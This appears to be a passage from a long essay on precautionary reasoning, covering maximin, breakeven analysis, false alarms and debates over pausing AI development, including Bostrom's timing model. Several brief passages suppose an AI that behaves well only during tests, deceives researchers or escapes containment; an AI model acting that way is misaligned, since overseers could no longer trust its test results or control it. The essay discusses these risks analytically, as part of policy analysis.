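The objection is that Gardiner's version is trivial. If a society can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for a dollar, of course it should. But real precautions cost much more and carry risks of their own. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions as fast as possible would make energy far more expensive, which would probably increase poverty and unemployment. Sunstein also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate even one of them, it might have nothing left to deal with a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

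Steel agrees that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Several rules that usually conflict with maximin would lead to the same choice, so the conditions don't show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive. Gardiner can reply that they at least identify what people should argue about. For example, he thinks the costs of stabilising emissions are manageable, while Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care so little about those costs. That reply seems right, but it makes the conditions a list of questions, and hard cases will still need another way to weigh the answers.

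Sunstein proposes a rough comparison that needs no probabilities. He would have people ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish unless losing $10 million would be a disaster.

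Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, makes this kind of comparison more exact with a number, α, between 0 and 1, which measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

In another of Sunstein's examples, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and a second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. If α is 1, the formula is the same as maximin and favours the first option. If α is 0.5, the first scores 2.5 and the second 4.5. The first scores higher only when α is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The formula shows how much pessimism the cautious choice requires, but it doesn't determine how pessimistic people ought to be, and they still have to agree on which best and worst cases are plausible enough to include.

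The next objection, which economists first made against Rawls, is that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, and the other is certain to be either very bad or almost terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, which looks absurd. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, and he recommends maximin only when there are none. He accepts that the objection has force if people know that the chance of disaster is in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

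Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein replies that his two dogs also make choices about cars and strangers, and that this doesn't give the dogs good grounds for their estimates. Similarly, someone can bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn without knowing anything about how many blue balls it contains. This is a good reply to the claim that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that people should stop using rough estimates, which may still be better than acting as if they knew nothing.

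Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually place a probability within some range, such as 2% to 30%. He largely accepts this but thinks a few exceptions matter a great deal, and he suggests that the chance of horrific harm from AI may be one.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends a more technical objection by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose a rule requires people always to choose the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe, and to treat two options as equally acceptable if their chances are the same. If two options have the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to pay $100 and less likely to pay $50, they are equally acceptable under the rule, although the first is plainly better. A defender could let other considerations break such ties, but Stewart proves a further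 conflict for a version without the rule about ties. Stewart's results don't depend on exact probabilities, so a defender can't escape them just by saying that the probabilities are unknown.

### Breakeven analysis

When people know the limits of a cost or benefit, they may be able to decide without knowing anything else. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Sunstein says the government should adopt it, because even the smallest benefit is larger than the cost. The same reasoning can count against precaution. If a new technology would do $500 million of harm and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake.

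Breakeven analysis also works with ranges of probability. If a $100 million precaution would certainly prevent a $5 billion disaster, it breaks even when the disaster has a 2% chance of happening. The precaution is worth its cost on average if experts agree that the chance is between 3% and 10%, but not if they agree that it is between 0.1% and 1%.

A range from 1% to 5% includes the breakeven point, so the method gives no answer. Sunstein gives an even harder case, in which a technology's harms and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. People may then do better to wait for more information, though waiting can lead to deaths if the danger is real, and they may not know enough to tell whether waiting is worthwhile.

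### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein also argues that strict versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. A rule that requires action against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment applies to regulations too, because they have risks of their own. The rule then forbids both regulating and not regulating.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that few people hold such a strict rule. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply answers the objection in many cases, but sometimes both dangers are serious. Banning nitrites, for example, would have removed one possible cause of fatal illness and made another more likely.

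Steel considers several ways out of this difficulty and finds them inadequate. One is to consider only threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence, but this doesn't help when the harm from the precaution is also well supported. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no good reason to leave that out.

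Steel's own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution doesn't also count against that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

A rule against practices that have a known way of causing fatal illness would count against nitrites because of cancer, and against a ban on nitrites because of botulism, so it couldn't consistently justify the ban. The Department of Agriculture's solution did much better, because producers greatly reduced the cancer risk while keeping the protection against botulism. Steel also suggests that the 2003 invasion of Iraq may be an action that no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend. Supporters presented it as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction, but a war can itself be a catastrophe.

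Steel thinks that strong measures against climate change pass the test. Severe warming could badly harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. A rule against catastrophes would therefore support the tax without forbidding it.

Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare an economic one with a medical one. This gap is serious because the result of the consistency test can depend entirely on what counts as a catastrophe. If someone showed that a carbon tax would cause famine in poor countries, Steel's rule might no longer recommend the tax.

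Manson also worries that Steel would count the same harm two or three times. Scientists would lean towards caution when assessing a product, governments would choose a cautious method for regulators, and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report. One remedy is to allow for caution at only one stage and say which. Steel might resist this, because he thinks scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without judging which mistakes would be worse.

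### The record of false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity didn't pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where they could, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles.

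| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

In one of the four false alarms, the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it doesn't have this effect on humans. In another, American regulators were slow to approve irradiating food to kill germs, a practice that later reviews found safe for consumers. The Department of Agriculture also had more corn planted in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest, as the disease had in 1970.

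The other false alarm did the most harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one of them died. The virus was similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

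Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their study supports a narrower conclusion, that many of the critics' favourite examples don't prove what the critics say. The 88 cases aren't a random sample of regulations, so they can't be used to estimate how often precautionary regulation is mistaken.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. If we set aside the 24 cases in the "no regulation", "part of the risk" and "reducing one risk" rows, 64 remain. False alarms make up about 6% of these if every undecided risk is real, and about 56% if none is. Hansen and Tickner's definition requires strong evidence of safety, which is rare even for harmless things, so it is hard to settle the undecided cases in the critics' favour.

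Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticizes the original study behind these figures on different grounds. Cox says some of its "real" risks are unproven, because the study treated disputed statistical associations as causes and deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but stand by the finding that genuine false alarms are few. If Cox is right about even some of the 28 "real" risks, that finding is much less secure.

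### Genetically modified crops

Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms among the undecided cases. The Nature Institute quotes another passage from the Environment Agency's 2013 report, which recommends a precautionary approach to modified crops to avoid "a late lessons case in the making". Gardiner had earlier suggested that they could meet his conditions for maximin.

In 2014 the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and several colleagues made a more radical case and called for severe limits on genetically modified organisms. They distinguished local harm, which people can recover from, from irreversible harm that spreads through a whole connected system. They argued that even a small risk of the second kind is intolerable if people keep taking it. For example, someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin a hundred times has a 63% chance of being ruined. They also thought past experience was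 a poor guide, because nobody can predict how all the parts of an ecosystem will interact.

Sunstein now says that genetically modified crops look badly out of date as an example of when to use maximin. Farmers have grown them on a large scale since the 1990s, and a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that those on the market were more dangerous to human health than conventional crops. Anyone who expected obvious harm to consumers within twenty years was probably wrong. This record is weaker evidence against a rare ecological collapse, because most years might pass without any sign of one.

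Even so, there were good objections to a general ban before this evidence came in. Sunstein points out that modified crops could provide cheap nutrition to people in extreme poverty, who have good reason to care about the gains. Some critics also worried that one type of corn would harm monarch butterflies or that modified salmon would escape from fish farms, but regulators could investigate and restrict these products separately. To justify treating all modified organisms alike, Taleb and colleagues needed to identify a credible way for an ordinary modified crop to cause worldwide ruin. The difficulty of predicting ecosystems isn't enough, because it also applies to new crops from conventional breeding.

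Precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives, just as people don't regret insuring a house that never burns down. A fair test of any precautionary argument therefore has to use what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it.

### Critical questions for precautionary arguments

Someone who recommends a precaution should be able to answer these questions:

1. Exactly what harm does the precaution guard against, and how much worse is it than the other possible outcomes?
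2. What makes the threat credible, apart from the fact that nobody can rule it out?
3. Can anyone give a range for the probability or the costs, and does breakeven analysis then settle the matter?
4. What would people give up, including the best outcome that the activity might bring?
5. Could the precaution cause harm as serious as the harm it prevents, so that the same rule would count against it?
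6. Would a cheaper or more limited precaution work nearly as well?
7. What evidence would be a reason to relax the precaution or end it?

A critic who raises the fifth question should also give some reason to expect the harm. Otherwise the critic is relying on a mere possibility, which is what Manson objected to in the weakest arguments for precaution.

Ford's advisers had good answers to the first two questions in 1976. A flu pandemic could kill huge numbers of people, and the new virus resembled a very deadly one. They did worse on the sixth. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making and storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. There was a serious objection to waiting, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.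 But the advisers should have weighed that delay against the risk of injecting 200 million people.

The seventh question mattered too. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, all with minor symptoms. Researchers in the United States found that the virus would probably cause only mild disease in monkeys. Officials reconsidered the programme but went ahead. If they had agreed beforehand on what evidence would make them switch to storing the vaccine, they would have found it harder to disregard those results.

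## Precautionary arguments for and against pausing AI

The arguments for vaccinating Americans against swine flu in 1976 and for pausing AI now both start from a threat that nobody can rule out. The possible harm from AI is far greater, but so are the benefits people might give up to avoid it. Anyone who uses maximin to defend a pause has to show that Gardiner's four conditions hold. The most disputed condition is that people care little about the gains they would give up, because some expect superintelligence to cure almost every disease.

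### Tokson's maximin argument

Tokson published his case for precaution in September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. (He vetoed it.) The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate how likely that is.
2. When a new technology poses a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case.
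3. Regulation reduces the risk of catastrophe.
4. So governments should regulate AI now instead of waiting for better estimates.

The third step does not follow from the second, because maximin compares how bad the worst outcomes are and ignores how likely they are. If AI could still cause extinction under the regulation, the worst case is the same either way, and maximin favors neither option. Tokson could repair the argument by saying that governments should make extinction less likely, which they can try to do without knowing exactly how likely it is. But governments would then need some way to decide how much to give up for a given reduction in risk.

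Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded probably outweighed the harms. This is sensible, but weighing benefits against harms is not maximin reasoning. The difference hardly matters for SB 1047, because basic safety requirements would probably have blocked few of AI's benefits to the public. A long pause could block many of them, so Tokson's argument supports light regulation much better than it supports a pause.

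### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to act. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment. In their view, there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage because many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, and scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring that threat. The right to life, which human rights treaties protect, then obliges states to act against it.

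Druzin and colleagues find some support in the courts. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care even where the evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also compare AI with climate change in 1991, when a diplomat from Vanuatu said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states couldn't wait for certainty.

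Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general principle of international law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and some lawyers think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also discuss a weaker reading, under which the principle allows states to restrict a technology but doesn't require them to. Even this reading could help a country defend its AI rules against a trade-law complaint.

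Even if the duty exists, it mainly requires countries to investigate the danger, take reasonable care and cooperate with each other. A duty to stop AI development would need a stronger rule, under which developers must prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues admit that this rule doesn't yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills. They still recommend the rule for AI because developers have the best access to the facts, and they would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms. Nobody fully understands even today's models, so that standard would probably keep nearly all of them off the market.

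The law professor John McGinnis objects that regulation would sacrifice certain and substantial benefits to prevent a danger that experts don't agree exists. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which doesn't mean that benefits must exceed costs. That is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't answer the objection. Cost-effectiveness helps a government find the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but people can still disagree about whether that level is worth what they would lose. The right to life doesn't settle that disagreement either. Druzin and colleagues mention that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect this right by improving health. If superintelligence would cure fatal diseases, people who would die during a delay could appeal to the same right.

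### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a delay designed to keep most of AI's benefits. In the group's *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but doesn't predict that governments will do it. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

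Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both countries could inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep those systems in sealed data centres, and set them to work on alignment. They would allow superintelligence only when they were confident that they could control it or give it the right goals.

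The plan also includes reasons not to wait much longer. The treaty might collapse, as several arms-control treaties have. A government might secretly use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous system, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will keep improving, and no one could verify the treaty once people could train dangerous models on a few scattered computers.

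Alexander argues that people would give up very little under the delay, and he expects cures for cancer by 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that would still roughly double every year. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." If they are right, the delay comes much closer than a permanent ban to meeting Gardiner's condition about forgone gains.

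These benefits come from a scenario that was deliberately written so that the American government makes only good decisions. It also assumes that guards and monitoring could contain systems as clever as the best human hackers. A real delay could bring fewer benefits and less safety. A strict follower of maximin would reject the plan anyway, because it involves building systems that might escape.

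### Bostrom's case for accepting risk

Bostrom has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people alive today might have good reason to accept a large risk. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without an enormous advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

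His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

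(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence extends life only modestly. Suppose people would have 60 years left instead of 40. The condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x has to be below about 33%.

If life after a successful launch is worth V times as much as the life people would otherwise have, launching is better when the probability of failure, x, is less than 1 − 1/V.

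| Value of life after success, compared with life without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 35 times (1,400 years) | 97% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 1.5 times (60 years) | 33% |
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 1.01 times | 1% |

Someone who cares little for the gains, as Gardiner's condition requires, is near the bottom of this table, and Bostrom is at the top. They could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to launch it.

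Bostrom accepts that people may not value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He therefore adds a standard adjustment from health economics to his later models, though in the simple model it would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

Someone who thinks about seventy years is a full life would want a much lower limit. Bostrom suspects that this view comes from associating old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about how anyone would value a life of 1,400 years.

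### When waiting is worthwhile

A choice between now and never leaves out a pause, so Bostrom also works out how long people should wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The model needs four numbers:

- p₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research lowers that risk.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.

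Another year of waiting costs each person roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. In return, the launch becomes safer. While the risk is high, a year of research removes a lot of it, but later each year removes less. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best time to wait is therefore

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 19%. Starting from 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get there. The table gives the best wait for other cases.

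| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but fairly slowly. If progress is fast, the risk is soon small enough to accept. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, unless the initial risk is so high that even a small reduction justifies waiting.

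Whether these numbers support Bostrom or the AI Futures Project depends partly on the initial risk. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, launching immediately gives people a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years, almost as long as the ten-year delay in the 2040 scenario, raises it to about 910. With an initial risk of 20%, a ten-year delay would reduce life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,020.

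Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Once AGI exists, he expects safety research to advance very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for perhaps a year, and then to slow down. In many versions of his model, the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before putting it into full use.

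Both this policy and the 2040 plan save the most important pause for when researchers have very capable systems to study. But Bostrom would sometimes speed up development before that point, while the AI Futures Project would slow it down. His advice depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess, and on researchers being able to contain and study the system safely. If the first AGI could deceive them or escape, the pause would come too late.

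In another version, the length of the pause depends on test results. Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. This seems wiser than fixing a date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a failure. The model also assumes that test results reflect the remaining risk, but a system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would pass and be launched early.

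### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) criticizes Bostrom's argument mainly for counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work, but including them makes a huge difference to the answer. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting forty years would cut it to less than 1%. But the life expectancy of people now alive would be only about 540 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, because most of them would die during the wait. An immediate launch is therefore better for someone who cares only about those people, but not for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives.

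Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other makes little overall difference, since old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this leaves out people who, like him, care about those not yet born. He also expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would say they would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the chance to live to 1,000, a guess that a survey could test.

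The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simple model would count this as an improvement, though most people would call it an atrocity. Anyone who cares about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction even worse, because if 97% of people died, about 250 million would survive and could have children.

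A defender could reply that killing people to benefit others is morally different from letting a dangerous technology go ahead. Many people also object to very unequal outcomes, and a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together avoids those. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the model leaves them out, so anyone who relies on them accepts that average life expectancy can't settle the question alone.

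Häggström would also require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's people before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a serious problem for the comparison with surgery, since surgeons normally need their patients' permission. But people with fatal illnesses haven't consented to a delay either. A vote might be the fairest way to decide, though the result would also bind those who voted against it.

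Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it is too high for the near term. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, and few of them will die in the next ten years. The model therefore overstates how many people would die in the early years of a delay, and a more realistic death rate would make the optimal delays longer.

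Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that this follows if we consider only people now alive. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states plainly that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but he then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion, and policymakers are more likely to remember that phrase than the caveat.

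### Whether a delay is reversible

A common argument for a pause is that extinction, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. On this view, people who are unsure whether it would be a mistake to pause or to continue should pause, because they could correct that mistake later. This is why Katja Grace thinks over-regulation is much less dangerous than under-regulation, and Rodriguez and Cox say that the 2040 plan would keep "the whole thing reversible".

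One reply, which Bostrom's figures suggest, is that ending a pause would not bring back the people who died during it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years. On the very generous assumption that an immediate and successful launch would have saved them all, a ten-year pause would save more lives than were lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, given a world population of about 8.3 billion. The actual breakeven point is lower, because no technology would stop every death on its first day, and lower still for anyone who counts future generations.

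The argument from reversibility is correct in its premise that extinction is much worse than a delay, but this doesn't show that a delay does little harm. The argument also assumes that the pause would end, and both wolajacy and Bostrom fear that it could become permanent. A permanent pause would forfeit everything superintelligence could have offered, so the comparison would be between two irreversible losses.

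In Bostrom's timing model, people wouldn't keep postponing the launch. If the best wait is nine years and they recalculate after one year, the risk has fallen and the best wait is now eight. Real governments might keep postponing it, though, if they found a new reason to wait each time or if safety research stalled and the risk stopped falling.

### What a pause is for

A ten-year delay that made AI no safer would lead to deaths without preventing any, so Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Bernie Sanders, "Pause to do what?", is a good question to ask about any proposed pause. A supporter of Sanders's immediate halt could answer that it would at least stop the danger from growing while people decided what to do. That is a reasonable start, but a plan for using the time would be a better answer.

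In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back development when it would be unsafe to continue. Restraint is valuable largely because it gives the other two time to improve. A pause would waste much of that time if nobody funded safety research or developed better tests.

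Supporters of a delay disagree about how to use it. The 2040 plan would have AI systems do most of the alignment research, so it can't begin by stopping all AI development. The group behind the plan has since moved towards an earlier halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a longer slowdown. Bostrom would use a pause mainly to examine a finished system before releasing it.

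Patel also claimed that a halt like Sanders's could make an AI takeover more likely, and Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Like Belrose, he says that research could move to less careful countries and that capabilities could jump suddenly. He adds that research could move to secret or military projects, and that a pause that came too early might seem pointless and lead people to refuse a later one when they needed it. Bostrom calls these possibilities plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, and if some turned out to be very likely, they would be reasons not to pause.

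The effects of a pause also depend on how it comes about. Bostrom thinks a pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals is relatively safe, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts such a lead at a few months, so the pause would be short. A government ban could last longer, though it might exempt the military. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would leave the fewest places for dangerous research to go, but would also be the hardest to end.

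### What would change the verdict

Most of the disagreement is about a few facts and values, and Bostrom's formula can show how much each one matters. The table starts with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.4 years |
| The initial risk is 20% | 8 months |
| The pause lowers the risk by only 1% a year | none |
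| Success gives people 60 more years instead of 1,400 | 20 years |
| Deaths before the launch fall at once to a tenth of the present rate | 32 years |
| Only humanity's survival matters, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 38 years |

The second and third rows depend on facts that nobody knows well. Safety researchers could help by finding out how quickly their methods reduce measurable dangers, though the results might not carry over to superintelligence. The third row also covers a pause that careful companies obey and careless ones ignore, since that would hardly lower the risk either.

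The row about deaths shows why Alexander's prediction of cancer cures by 2035 is so important to the case for delay. If weaker AI systems can provide most of the medical benefits, people lose much less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a far longer wait, but he doesn't expect one soon, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

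The last row reflects a difference in values that no experiment could settle. Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first. But that person should be willing to wait about four times as long as someone who cares only about people now alive.

Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland disagree mostly about the facts. According to Lifland, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that AI had great benefits and could be built safely. Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require a deal with China. If China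 refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

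## How to test a slippery-slope argument

Critics of a temporary AI pause often object mainly to the permanent ban they think would follow. People have argued the same way against gun registration, identity cards and assisted dying. These arguments are hard to check because someone can admit the first step is harmless and still oppose it for fear of what others may do years later.

### Walton's scheme

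Walton's version of the slippery-slope argument has six premises. In his main example, a student called Alice is thinking about trying heroin after someone offers her a free sample at a party, and her father, Bob, advises her not to.

| Premise | Alice's case |
|---|---|
| First step: someone is considering an action. | Alice is considering taking heroin once. |
| Sequence: the action would lead to another, and that one to more. | She would probably take it again, perhaps with no visible harm at first. |
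| Grey zone: part of the sequence has no clear beginning or end. | Some people become addicted much faster than others. |
| Initial control: the person can stop until some point in the grey zone. | At first, Alice could stop. |
| Loss of control: after that point, the person can't stop. | Once addicted, she would have to go on. |
| Catastrophe: the sequence ends in disaster. | She could lose her family, her career, her health or her life. |

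Bob concludes that Alice shouldn't take heroin even once. His argument is defeasible, since some addicts recover with medical help, but it is a good one.

Walton calls the factors that push people along the sequence "drivers". Pleasure would make Alice likely to take heroin again, and withdrawal symptoms would later make it hard to stop. In policy arguments, the drivers include precedent, public acceptance and vague wording. Walton's scheme doesn't require anyone to name a driver, but without one it is hard to see why the first step would lead any further.

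Alice can't rely on a plan to stop before she reaches the grey zone, because she doesn't know where it begins. She can find out how quickly she becomes addicted only by taking the drug.

Most arguments from negative consequences aren't slippery slopes. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, compare two arguments against legalising cannabis. The objection that more people would get respiratory disease from smoking is a plain argument from consequences, but the objection that people would think better of harder drugs and might later legalise cocaine is a slippery slope, because the harm depends on a further decision. Van der Burg (1993), in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, makes a similar distinction between actions and events. A warning that a snowball could start an avalanche isn't a slippery-slope argument, because throwing the snowball is the only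 action involved.

The paradox of the heap also has a grey zone. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that someone could keep taking single grains until only one was left and still have a heap. This is a puzzle about the word "heap", and it involves no catastrophe or loss of control, since the person can stop at any time. People can also choose a boundary where there is no natural one. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, but a speed limit of 30 still works.

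### Whether the scheme is too narrow

Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, doubts that all slippery slopes involve a grey zone. People who use the argument against abortion, for example, usually think the danger lies in the first step, not in a later loss of control. Hinton also considers the heroin example a plain argument from consequences, because an addict who takes more of the drug isn't making a reasoned decision.

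Hinton would reserve the name for arguments about principles, which have this form:

- Accepting proposal A would break a principle that people have accepted until now.
- People need that principle to argue against later proposals, up to Z.
- Z is clearly undesirable.
- So people should reject A.

Some American campaigners argued that same-sex marriage would lead to marriages with children, close relatives or animals. Hinton grants that same-sex marriage broke the principle that marriage is between a man and a woman. But that principle was never the reason for forbidding the other marriages, since a man can't marry his sister or a little girl although both are female. The second premise is therefore false. The third premise can also be false, as it would have been if a nineteenth-century gentleman had warned that votes for women would lead to the disaster of a woman prime minister. He would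 have predicted the outcome correctly, but it wasn't a disaster.

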